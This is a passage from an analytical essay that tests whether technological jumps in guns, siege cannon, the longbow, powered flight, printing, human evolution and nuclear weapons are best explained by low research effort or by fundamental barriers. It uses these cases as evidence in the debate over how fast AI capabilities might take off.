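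Kott and colleagues compared five possible growth curves. One was a plain exponential, in which the FoR grows by the same percentage every year. In three others the percentage itself rises smoothly. The fifth consists of two exponentials with a break in 1832, close to the invention of the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse gun. The authors preferred one of the smoothly accelerating curves:

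log₁₀ FoR = 1 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

On this curve, the FoR grows by about 0.8% a year in 1400, 1.5% in 1600 and 3% in 2000. They believed this was the longest exponential or faster-than-exponential trend reported for any technology.

The curve with a break fits the whole dataset slightly better. It accounts for 96.1% of the variation, against 95.5% for the smooth curve, and also scores better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But the smooth curve was better at predicting later weapons from only the data available in 1800 or 1900, with an average error of 11%, against 15% for the curve with a break. The results are close, so the data don't clearly show whether progress accelerated steadily or shifted to a faster rate around the 1830s. Either would be consistent with Martin's view, since a rise in the growth rate is not the same as a jump in the level.

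A more serious problem with using this study as evidence of smoothness is that Kott and colleagues chose the exponents so that the FoR would follow a regular curve, and they left open whether it measures performance at all. The exponents also depend on which curve one assumes. With the plain exponential, the exponent for rate of fire falls to 0.02, so a gun that fired a hundred times as fast would score only 10% higher. They sensibly rejected this result, but it shows how easily the measure can be fitted to a trend. A smooth FoR therefore can't independently prove that guns improved smoothly. The fit still means something, because a few exponents could not force more than 120 weapons onto a curve if their properties varied at random. But almost any set of properties that mostly rise over 800 years would probably give a respectable fit.

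The formula can also hide a jump in one property. A gun that fired thirty times as fast as its predecessor but was otherwise identical would score less than four times as high. If automatic fire caused a discontinuity in firing rate, the FoR would rise only modestly.

Gaps of several decades are hard to see on a curve that covers more than five powers of ten. The wheel-lock musket scores about three and a half times what the smooth curve predicts for 1595, a level the curve doesn't reach until about 1670. The Berdan rifle is about 36 years behind the curve. The musket's lead over the curve doesn't show that it was a 75-year discontinuity, because the right comparison is with the best guns of a few years earlier. But the curve's close overall fit doesn't rule that out either.

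The table also shows that progress was uneven. Between 1595 and 1722 the FoR rose by only 60%, or about 0.4% a year. Over the next 148 years it became 19 times as large, almost entirely because of longer range. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken nearly 800 years. It probably came in several steps, since rifling, better bullets and breech-loading all contributed, but eight weapons are too few to show how large each step was.

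The paper also forecasts small arms in 2050. Its curve implies a FoR about six times that of the best current weapon, and it argues that known research could deliver nearly all of this, mainly through computerised aiming. It explicitly assumes no major discontinuity. That is reasonable for a research manager who wants a baseline, but it means that the forecast can't be evidence against a discontinuity.

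I think the fair reading is that guns improved gradually over centuries and rather unevenly over decades.

### Cannon and castle walls

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff depends on gradual effects as well as gradual improvement in performance. Siege cannon fit this argument poorly. According to *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993), they had been improving for about a century when, within a few decades, they ended the long advantage of castles over besiegers.

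At the siege of Berwick in 1333, English guns knocked down houses and churches, but the town held out until its food ran low. Early cannon were no more powerful than older siege engines, but they were loud, frightening and cheap. In 1353 a small gun cost 13s 4d, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older engine that shot large bolts. Gunmakers later built much bigger guns. A cannon of 1375 fired 100-pound stones, and one from about 1420 fired a stone of more than 1,500 pounds.

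Sieges still took months. Rouen held out for nearly six months in 1418–19, and Cherbourg in 1418 and Meaux in 1421 each held out for seven. Hunger forced all three to surrender. Around 1420 a German author still argued that a well-equipped castle with good gunners could hold off any attacker until help arrived.

Yet in 1430 Burgundian guns took the castle of Choisy in a few days. Harfleur resisted an English siege for more than three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French in 1449 after a bombardment of seventeen days. At Blaye in 1451, the walls were down in many places within five days. The contrast at Harfleur exaggerates the improvement in guns, because the English had relatively weak artillery and the French had some of the best in Europe. But in 1450 the French also captured a string of fortresses that had previously needed long sieges.

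Rogers attributes the change to several improvements between 1400 and 1430. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large cannon from about 1 to 1.5 times the diameter of the ball to at least three times. The powder then pushed the ball for longer, so it flew faster and straighter. A long barrel also worked even if some gas leaked, so gunners no longer had to seal each ball with wet mud and wait for it to dry. The old procedure was so slow that when one gunner fired three shots in a day, people thought he must be in league with the devil, and he had to make a pilgrimage to Rome.

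Guns and powder became more economical too. Ironworkers wasted less iron by adding limestone during smelting, and the price of cannon fell by about a third as smiths gained experience. Powder makers started mixing the ingredients wet and then drying them into grains, which burn much faster than loose powder. Some gunners claimed this made the powder three times as strong.

None of these changes looks like a revolution by itself. Their combined effect was abrupt partly because defenders can repair a wall. Suppose a garrison has food for 180 days and can repair 10 units of damage a day, and the wall gives way once it has 100 units of unrepaired damage. Then

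days to breach = 100 / (damage per day − 10)

Guns that do 9 units of damage a day never break through, and the siege lasts 180 days. At 11 units the wall falls in 100 days, at 15 in 20 days and at 20 in 10 days. Going from 9 units to 20 makes the guns a little over twice as destructive but cuts the siege to an eighteenth of its length. These numbers are invented, but walls really were repaired during sieges. At Dax, French gunners aimed smaller guns at the breaches to stop the defenders from closing them.

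Cannon don't fit either of Martin's exceptions. Plenty of people were working on them, so this wasn't a low-effort case. They were useful long before they could break down a strong wall, so it wasn't a fundamental case either. Those early uses kept gunmakers in business, which made the improvement gradual. The effect was sudden because strong walls held until cannon were powerful enough to break them. Someone who tracked only the size and power of the guns could have seen steady progress and still have been badly surprised by the 1430s and 1440s.

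Whether this change was sudden depends on the timescale. Rogers allows a military revolution to take up to a century, and this one took a few decades. He notes that some scholars deny that cannon changed the balance between attack and defence, but he thinks accounts from the time contradict them. The attackers' advantage lasted about a century, until builders learned to protect towns with low earthwork fortresses in the 1520s to 1540s.

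Rogers compares this history to punctuated equilibrium, the biological theory that species change in short bursts separated by long periods of near-stability. The historian Geoffrey Parker, who wrote a book on how military innovation helped Europeans build overseas empires, has since taken up the same idea. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, Parker (2022) plans to describe episodes of intense change within a long process of adaptation. That account is compatible with steady improvement in weapons, but it fits less well with steady growth in their effects.

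### Why armies gave up the bow

Historians disagree about whether armies simply chose the better weapon, so the disappearance of the bow may not show when guns overtook it. Russian cavalry replaced their bows with pistols and short muskets during the seventeenth century, but Ostrowski argues that bows remained the better weapon on horseback until the mid-nineteenth century. A mounted archer could shoot 6 to 15 arrows a minute, whereas a rider with a musket had to stop or dismount to reload.

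Ostrowski's explanation is that archers were hard to train. The 172 longbows recovered from the *Mary Rose*, an English warship that sank in 1545, most commonly had a draw weight of about 150 to 160 pounds. Skeletons from the ship had twisted spines and unusually dense arm and shoulder bones, apparently from years of archery practice. A ruler who wanted a large army could train men to use guns in much less time. Ostrowski adds that Russian tactics had given cavalry a more defensive role. He presents all this as a hypothesis, since Russian sources from the time contain very little about the reasons.

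Gervase Phillips, a historian of early modern warfare, argued that guns simply outperformed the longbow. Ostrowski replies that Phillips relied on an early estimate that the *Mary Rose* bows had a draw weight of about 70 pounds, which later analysis showed was far too low. Bow vs. Musket's *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (2017) disputes the explanation that guns took less training. It traces that explanation to a theory from the 1950s and says the evidence completely contradicts it. Price may have mattered more. Krenn and colleagues report that early guns cost less than half as much as crossbows, though they also mention the shorter training.

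England kept the longbow unusually late. When Henry VIII invaded France in 1513, his army of more than 30,000 still included many archers, although the harquebus of 1455 scores more than twice as high as the longbow on Kott's formula. Older historians saw this as backwardness. *Change and Continuity in English Armies, 1453–1513* (Spencer, 2025) describes a more recent view that the English had little reason to change, because armies with bows and bills (long-handled bladed weapons) kept winning. One such army beat the Scots at Flodden, also in 1513.

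The bow may not deserve all the credit for those victories. DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, describes a long tradition of historians who believed that the longbow alone decided many English battles. DeVries (2015), in *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt*, objects that retellings of the battle have too often treated technology as the deciding factor. If historians can't agree on how much a weapon contributed to a single battle, any curve of "military effect" over centuries will be very uncertain.

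Politics could keep a good weapon out of use. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, argue that the longbow was the best missile weapon of the late Middle Ages but that only England was stable enough for its rulers to risk adopting it. French and Scottish rulers settled for the crossbow. According to Rogers, Charles VI of France abandoned a plan for universal archery training because the common archers, if they gathered together, would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles. When a later ruler lifts a ban of this kind, the weapon's arrival can look sudden even if the weapon itself has barely changed.

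## Powered flight and other cases put down to low effort

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled, powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine. Martin attributed most of this jump to low effort, since far fewer people had worked on flying machines than on guns.

### How the Wrights did it

The Wright brothers began studying flight in 1896, after the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they describe two schools of experimenters. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, and the inventor Hiram Maxim concentrated on powered machines, while Lilienthal and the engineer Octave Chanute concentrated on gliding. The Wrights joined the second school. They thought it wasteful to put expensive engines on wings that nobody knew how to control.

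Lilienthal had steered by shifting his body, which gives only a limited force, while gusts push harder on larger wings. The Wrights twisted the wings instead, so that the air restored the balance with a force that grew with the size of the wings and the speed of the wind. But the wing that met the air at a steeper angle also had more drag, so it slowed down and dropped. They eventually solved this with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting wings.

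The Wright brothers' 1901 glider lifted much less than the published tables of air pressure predicted. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* describes how they responded by building a wind tunnel from an old grinder and scraps of wood, making balances from hacksaw blades and wire, and measuring nearly 50 wing shapes. The brothers later wrote that they had cast the older data aside, which understates their debt to Lilienthal. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, almost every part of their scientific approach had a precedent in his work, and they began the tunnel tests to confirm his data.

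In the autumn of 1902 the Wright brothers made nearly 1,000 glides, several of them longer than 600 feet. They then needed an engine of at least 8 horsepower that weighed no more than 200 pounds. They couldn't buy a suitable one, so they designed their own and had it running within six weeks. It produced about 12 horsepower. Their propellers turned 66% of that into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's had.

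The longest flight of 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Later machines sometimes rolled over in a turn, whatever the pilot did, and the Wright brothers didn't fully solve this until the end of September 1905. On 5 October they flew about 24 miles. They then stopped flying until May 1908 while they built new machines and looked for buyers. On 31 December 1908 Wilbur flew about 77 miles in France.

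According to the magazine *Financial History* (2017), the Wrights spent less than $1,000 in total on their first machine, and Langley spent 70 times as much on his. The Wrights' only employee was Charlie Taylor, a machinist they hired in 1901 to handle repairs and sales in the bicycle shop. Their sister Katharine managed the business while they were away, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*.

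Langley had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he had a $50,000 grant from the War Department and an engine of more than 50 horsepower. When the grant ran out, he used private donations to the Smithsonian, according to Financial History. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. According to an account from Monash University, he spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses a full-size machine would have to bear. Maxim had given up after spending $100,000, and the French government had paid for an unsuccessful machine by Clément Ader.

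The winning team was therefore tiny, as the low-effort case predicts, but it had serious rivals. Langley and Maxim together spent at least 170 times as much as the Wrights, but on the engine-first approach, so the approach that worked was much more neglected than the field as a whole.

### Few people, or no useful steps?

Peter Meyer, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, has come close to counting the people involved. For *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (2025), he collected about 14,000 patents from around the world, along with publications and short biographies of the inventors. The yearly figures below are his sample sizes divided by the length of each period, so they are minimums.

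| Period | Aeronautical patents a year | New contributors a year | Patents with a firm as applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1880–99 | 43 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 1900–05 | 115 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 1906–10 | 850 | 92 | 4.5% |
| 1911–14 | 910 | 63 | 8.0% |
| 1915–18 | 530 | 28 | 24.3% |

Even these numbers are too high as a measure of early work on aeroplanes, because more than half of the patents before 1900 were for balloons and other lighter-than-air craft, and over 40% repeated or extended an earlier patent. The rush of newcomers began only in 1907, after public demonstrations of powered flight, so Martin was right that few people were working on the problem before then.

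The first powered flight built on decades of experiments in many countries. Meyer's *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* describes how inventors shared their results in journals, clubs and letters. Up to 1905, aeronautical patents grew by 5–7% a year, about as fast as patents in general.

It is harder to show that low effort was the main cause of the jump, because the field had a good reason to be small. Investors stayed away because there was nothing to sell until an aeroplane worked, and Martin conceded that there are few useful stages between gliding and flying. The German patent office classified Lilienthal's glider under "Sport". Meyer found that early experimenters rarely wrote about starting a business, and the Wrights at first had no thought of recovering their money.

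However, powered flight did have many technical stages. In the autumn of 1903 the Wrights' glider stayed up for over a minute, slightly longer than their best powered flight that December. If ten times as many people had been building gliders in the 1890s, different workshops would probably have found good lift data and reliable controls in different years, and the first powered flight would have looked like a smaller advance. But someone would have had to fund them for years without a product.

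So the two causes probably worked together. The lack of anything to sell kept the field small, and the small field allowed one team to take several technical steps at once. We can't tell from the history which cause mattered more, so Martin's view that low effort was the main cause is a reasonable guess.

There is also a rival explanation, in which engines matter more than either. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, compared the power of historical engines with their weight and found that people flew at around the time engines matched the muscles of birds. He concluded that insight and experiment decided who flew first, but not in which decade. The physics of level flight shows how a strong engine can make up for poor design:

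power needed = weight × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

The Wrights' 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and flew at about 45 feet per second. With 12 horsepower and propellers that were 66% efficient, its wings had to produce nearly 8 pounds of lift for every pound of drag. A team with half that lift-to-drag ratio and 50% efficient propellers would have needed about 32 horsepower, ignoring the weight of the larger engine, and Langley's engine already produced more than 50.

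This makes it plausible that somebody else would have flown within a few years. But a powerful engine doesn't keep an aircraft balanced or hold it together, as Langley found. Kokotajlo's dataset is also incomplete and covers only one invention. If he is right, though, more work on flying machines in the 1880s would have brought flight forward by less than the low-effort explanation suggests. Flight would then be a sudden effect of steady improvement, like the fall of castle walls to cannon.

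### Whether flight was a jump at all

The ability to fly under power appeared suddenly, but the first aeroplane was nearly useless. According to American Heritage, it had barely enough power to stay in the air and was violently unstable in pitch, and almost nobody noticed its flight. In 1904, reporters who heard of flights lasting several minutes were not very interested, because airships had already flown for longer. Like the first handguns, the aeroplane was at first worse than the best existing alternative.

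Powered flight took a long time to become efficient. AI Impacts (2020) estimated how far various aircraft can fly on an amount of energy proportional to their weight. On its central estimates, the Wrights' Model B of 1910 could fly about twice as far as their 1903 machine. The Vickers Vimy, which made the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, could fly four times as far as the 1903 machine, the P-51 Mustang of the Second World War nine times as far, and the Airbus A320 eleven times as far. Commercial effects were also slow to appear. Around 1911 there was hardly any passenger traffic, and military and postal contracts were small.

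Distance is a better candidate for a jump, since the Wrights' longest flight grew about 150-fold in under two years. Extra effort can't explain this, because the same two people did the work before newcomers entered the field. The increase looks more like the result of supplying a missing part. An aircraft that may roll over in any turn can't safely stay up for long, and once the brothers fixed that problem, they could fly until the fuel ran out.

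Shah, in a later comment on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, accepted that flight went from zero to one but thought this had little relevance to AI, because few people had been working on flight and the first aeroplane had little effect on anything people cared about. This seems a sound defence of Christiano, whose claim is about abilities that many people are trying to improve. It also means flight is weak evidence for a jump with large immediate effects.

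### The printing press

In the same comment, Shah explained the printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg developed around 1440, in a similar way. He estimated that Europeans were then producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, using about 25,000 person-years of labour. He argued that presumably far less labour went into finding better ways to copy books, just as research on machine translation is much smaller than the translation business.

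Shah's figures imply that each manuscript took half a person-year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) cites an estimate that a scribe needed 136 days to copy a Bible, so his figures imply an average manuscript about as long as a Bible, which is probably too long. But even 5,000 scribes would have been a large workforce compared with a handful of inventors.

A more serious objection is that Shah counted the people who copied books rather than the people who tried to improve copying. A low-effort explanation depends on the second number, which he could only presume was small. If it was, printing is also a problem for Martin's argument that valuable technologies attract effort, because a large and obvious market would have existed for centuries with very little research into better ways of copying.

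Low effort may not fully explain the case of Gutenberg's printing system either. Europeans were already printing from carved wooden blocks, so useful intermediate stages existed, which is evidence against a fundamental barrier. But the system combined cast metal type, oil-based ink and a press, and depended on cheap paper. Papermakers had supplied that, much as the car industry helped develop the engines that made flight possible.

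The size of the jump is uncertain too. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins for each section of a book and produced 1,025 copies, whereas a scribe might have charged one florin for a single copy. That is a 341-fold fall in cost, but the saving depends on the print run:

cost of a scribe's copy / cost of a printed copy = number of copies / 3

Printing saved nothing over copying by hand for three copies, but it was 33 times cheaper for 100, roughly the average edition in the 1450s. So printing saved more when more readers wanted the same text.

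The records of prices and output are poor. AI Impacts had only 32 English price quotations from before 1450. Prices also seem to have fallen around 1350, possibly because paper replaced parchment. If one includes that earlier fall, the press may only have continued the trend. The output data show a 180-year discontinuity in 1500, but they are totals for whole centuries, and they also show a 161-year discontinuity in 900, long before Gutenberg.

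Some of the growth in book production had nothing to do with technology. Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimate in *Charting the "Rise of the West"* that production grew by about 1% a year on average over thirteen centuries. In the Middle Ages, the numbers of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns together explain almost 60% of the variation in books produced per person.

### Human evolution

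Martin extended the low-effort explanation to human intelligence, building on Christiano's point that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. He argued that for most of its history natural selection raised intelligence only occasionally and indirectly, when being smarter helped animals win social competition, and that it then briefly favoured intelligence itself, which rose rapidly but continuously. He compared this with flight, where little happened until a burst of activity produced massive gains.

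A reader objected that evolution always favours reproductive fitness. Martin agreed, but replied that the traits that raise fitness change as the environment changes.

If Martin is right, the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a much weaker argument for a jump in AI. An explosion in ability would suggest a threshold near the human level if selection for intelligence had been equally strong from early primates to humans. But if selection became much stronger, the gap partly reflects how little chimpanzees had been selected for intelligence. Christiano noted that humans also outperform chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much less striking margin.

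Martin's evidence for this is thin. He pointed out that nothing shows selection for intelligence to have been roughly constant, but that doesn't show that it came in a burst. Biologists have a standard equation for the relationship between selection and its results:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the parents' average for a trait and the whole population's. If parents score 2 points above average on a trait with a heritability of 0.5, their children will score about 1 point above the old average. The selection differential is therefore evolution's equivalent of effort, and Martin claims that it rose sharply for intelligence in our ancestors. Testing this would require knowing the selection differential over millions of years, but fossils mostly preserve skull size.

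Brain size shows little sign of a sudden burst. The figure Yudkowsky used, fivefold growth in five million years, works out to less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation, assuming 25-year generations. Very weak selection could have produced that growth.

Another explanation is culture. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who took part in the later session with Yudkowsky and Christiano, summarised the gradualist view as saying that human brains reached a threshold at which culture could accumulate, and that culture then built the spaceships. In this explanation brains improve gradually, but culture starts to accumulate only past a threshold. If each generation forgets slightly more than it discovers, knowledge never builds up. A small improvement in learning could reverse that and eventually have enormous effects, without any increase in selection for intelligence.

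If Martin is right that evolution produced human intelligence with only a brief period of direct selection, intelligence may be easier to create than people assumed. He thought this should make people expect AGI to take less work, even though it removes one reason to expect a jump.

### How to measure effort

To confirm a low-effort explanation, a historian would ideally count the people and money devoted to a technology before and after its breakthrough. If the explanation is right, effort should be small beforehand, and progress should come in smaller steps once more teams join. A rise in spending isn't enough, since spending also rose enormously during the Manhattan Project to build nuclear weapons, which Martin considers the purest fundamental case.

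A count of the effort put into powered flight should separate rival approaches, because Langley's $70,000 contributed little to the Wrights' method of controlling an aircraft. It should also include work in related industries. Meyer's data leave out most engine patents, and Kokotajlo considers engine work decisive.

Patent counts can even fall as effort rises. During the First World War, governments and companies spent much more on aircraft research, but inventors filed fewer patents because they didn't want the enemy to read them. Two leading pioneers, Alberto Santos-Dumont and Lawrence Hargrave, refused on principle to patent their aeronautical inventions. Even so, flight is unusually well documented. To measure the effort behind printing, one would need to know how many people in the 1430s were trying to find a faster way to copy a book, and there is probably no record of that.

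## Nuclear weapons: the standard example of a jump

Martin used the atomic bomb as his main example of the fundamental case because he thought a fission chain reaction wouldn't occur until many breakthroughs came together.

### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom and releases energy. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), describes how the world's physicists had missed it for four years. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize in 1938 for their supposed discovery.

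A splitting atom also releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he saw its military uses. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had the same idea within about a week. By late April, Joliot-Curie's team had published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible.

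The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all started bomb programmes. Albert Einstein and Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but for the next three years a poorly run committee managed the American programme with very little money. When British scientists sent over an encouraging report in 1941, the head of the committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and then helped persuade the American government to take the project seriously.

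The hardest part was producing enough material for a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, part of an online history of the project, describes a May 1942 review that found no front-runner among the possible methods and recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible. According to Gosling's official history for the department, the reviewers had plenty of money and were unwilling to abandon any method while the outcome of the war might depend on it. General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September, and Roosevelt gave his final approval in December.

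Ord reports that the programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4% of American GDP. Yet its total cost equalled only nine days of the country's war spending. Around 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge plants separated the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb from the common form. Research, including all of the Los Alamos laboratory, took 8%.

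The K-25 Atomic History Center's *The Manhattan Project* dates the first test to 16 July 1945, and the American bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to 6 and 9 August. The bombings came only six and a half years after Hahn's discovery.

### Seven thousand years in one step

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion from one unit of mass of that explosive. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, has a factor of about 0.5, and the best explosive of the early 1940s had a factor of a little under 2. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares these with Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, which had a factor of about 4,500.

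Katja Grace (2015) illustrated the jump with tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

To express the jump in years, AI Impacts assumes that progress is exponential, so that each doubling takes the same time. If we take 1.8 as the score of the best earlier explosive, the calculation is roughly:

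doublings from 800 to 1942 = log₂(1.8 / 0.5) = 1.85

years per doubling = 1,142 / 1.85 = about 620

doublings in the jump = log₂(4,500 / 1.8) = 11.3

size of the jump = 11.3 × 620 = about 7,000 years

The exact number means little, because it extrapolates a trend measured over fewer than two doublings to a jump of more than eleven. The trend may also have been speeding up. In a post for AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa notes that the energy in a given mass of conventional explosive rose by 20% in the century before 1945. At that rate, a doubling takes 380 years and the jump equals about 4,300 years of progress. AI Impacts tried other trends and always got more than three thousand years. A straight-line trend from gunpowder to 1942 would give about four million years.

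The result holds for the Hiroshima bomb as well as for Fat Man. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT and weighed 4,400 kilograms, according to *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy. That is about 3,400 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, or a jump of about 6,700 years by the calculation above. If anything, these figures understate the change, because they include the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of a conventional one.

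Nuclear weapons then kept improving very fast. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times TNT. That is another ten doublings in fifteen years, almost as many as in the original jump.

### No cheaper than TNT

AI Impacts also compared the cost of an explosion of a given size. Its figures, in 2014 dollars, show no such leap in 1945.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
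| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The $16,800 comes from dividing $335 million, the estimated cost of one more bomb, by its yield of 20,000 tons. The $111,000 comes from spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. On either figure, the early bombs gave less explosive energy per dollar than TNT.

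The evidence is weak, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The $335 million figure is adjusted for inflation from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. Ord estimates that the Oak Ridge plants cost $97 million to run for each uranium bomb they supplied. With the same adjustment for inflation, that is about $87,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or eight times the price of TNT. But conventional bombs may have cost a good deal more than the table's figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate, which cover only the chemicals, while the figures for atomic bombs cover much more.

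Buyers of explosives care about how much they get for their money, so cost is the kind of quantity that Christiano expects to improve smoothly. Judged by cost, nuclear weapons fit this expectation, at least in 1946.

But weight mattered to air forces too. A bomber that carries five tons needs 3,000 flights to deliver 15,000 tons of TNT, while the Hiroshima bomb delivered the same energy in one. This comparison somewhat overstates the atomic bomb's advantage, because one large explosion wastes much of its energy on what it has already destroyed. Someone who followed only the price of explosive energy would have seen almost no sign of this change in August 1945.

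An anonymous critic in the comments on Korzekwa's post accused people who want to "dissolve" historical jumps of searching until they find a measure on which the jump disappears. Every technology probably has some measure on which it improved smoothly over some period, so the claim that one exists can never be wrong, and we learn nothing from it.

It is fair to object to choosing the measure afterwards. The remedy is to decide beforehand which quantity would change what people can do. For bombs, that was probably the destruction one aircraft could cause, and by that measure nuclear weapons were an enormous jump.

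### Four possible causes

The most obvious cause is a large gap in how much energy materials hold. Conventional explosives release energy from chemical bonds between atoms, whereas nuclear weapons release energy from inside the nucleus. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace lists the energy held by various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. The weakest nuclear source, decaying tritium, holds about 580,000, and uranium holds about 80 million. Nothing on the list falls between 142 and 580,000, so no fuel was available for a bomb of intermediate strength.

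A new technology can have much more potential than the old one without producing a jump in performance, though. Grace points out that jet-powered cars can go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first jet cars to beat them were only slightly faster. In principle, the first nuclear weapon could also have wasted nearly all of its energy and been no better than TNT.

A second possible cause of the jump is the critical threshold. A chain reaction dies out unless each fission causes at least one more on average, which requires enough of the right material in one place. Grace thought this ruled out feeble nuclear weapons. She argued that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and put a little work into them each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons at all and then suddenly powerful ones.

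A reader objected to Grace's claim that weak nuclear bombs were impossible. The United States later built a weapon with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a badly made bomb can fizzle. Another reader replied that Grace was concerned with energy per kilogram, and that the small weapon is much closer to other nuclear weapons by that measure. The second reader added that a weak bomb matters to the argument only if it would have been easier to make than a strong one, but neither reader knew if that was the case. Grace's claim is therefore too strong, but she may still be right that nobody would have built a weak bomb first.

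In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written a month earlier, Grace had argued that the threshold explains only a minuscule part of the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating the right kind of uranium mattered until after Hahn's discovery, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if there had been no threshold and bombs had grown steadily stronger over those seven years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year. Conventional explosives also work by chain reactions, she added, so chain reactions can't be what distinguishes nuclear weapons.

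Grace's two arguments are compatible because they concern different histories. The threshold would have made a great difference if people had worked on nuclear weapons slowly for centuries. In fact, people went from discovery to bomb so quickly that the years in between could hide only a little gradual progress.

However, the January argument takes the date of the discovery as given. If a speck of uranium could explode weakly, somebody would probably have noticed long before 1938, and nuclear explosives might have had a slow early history like that of gunpowder. The late discovery, which is the third possible cause, may therefore be partly due to the threshold. By the time physicists understood fission, industry was large enough to exploit it within a few years, which would not have been possible in 1800.

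The fourth is the surge in spending, which rose more than a hundredfold after 1942. Grace found it puzzling that the jump coincided with one of the most expensive projects in history if the laws of nature made a jump inevitable however little anyone spent.

She suggested that the minimum size of a bomb might have encouraged the spending, because a government that couldn't buy a slightly better explosive had to choose between a huge project and nothing. Similarly, most people would buy toothpaste in tubes if they could, but they would buy large buckets if it came in nothing smaller.

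Alternatively, nuclear weapons may have been such a good bargain that the United States could afford to pay heavily for speed. It would make sense to keep paying until the bomb was no longer cheaper than ordinary explosives, which would also explain why the costs came out so close in 1946. Grace called these guesses speculative. (She also gave the project's cost as $19 billion in the money of the time, about ten times too much, but this doesn't affect the reasoning.)

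*Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay prompted by Richard Rhodes's history of the project, gives some support to the second explanation. It attributes most of the cost to the rush. Whenever the managers had to choose among three approaches, they pursued all three, and after the war many countries built bombs, or came close, for much less.

The energy gap between fission and chemical explosives explains the size of the jump, while the other causes mainly explain when it came and whether anything came before it. Without the surge in spending, somebody would presumably have built much the same bomb several years later. If physicists had understood fission in 1900, the first bomb would have had to wait for industry to develop, but it would still have been extremely powerful. Without the energy gap, no amount of money or secrecy could have made an explosive thousands of times stronger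 than TNT.

### Centrifuges, Monte Carlo and missing parts

To illustrate the fundamental case, Martin imagined a Manhattan Project that had uranium centrifuges but lacked the Monte Carlo algorithms needed to simulate the implosion of a sphere. He wrote that this project would have produced only "mostly-useless metal". The actual project succeeded without either the centrifuges or the algorithms.

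Centrifuges separate the two forms of uranium by spinning them. According to the Department of Energy, Groves dropped centrifuges from consideration soon after he took charge in 1942. But Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found that development continued until early 1944, by which time engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from other processes at Oak Ridge. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges practical only after the war. Centrifuges then became the most efficient method by far, and Ord thinks the wartime teams could also have made them practical if they had questioned the centrifuge's basic design.

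Monte Carlo methods estimate an answer by running many random trials. *Hitting the Jackpot* (Summerscales, 2023) traces the idea to 1946, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from brain surgery. He wondered how often a game would come out, and realised that playing a hundred games and counting the successes would be easier than calculating the odds. *Los Alamos Bets On ENIAC* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) dates the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation to April 1948, almost three years after Hiroshima. Fermi had used a similar method in the 1930s but never published it.

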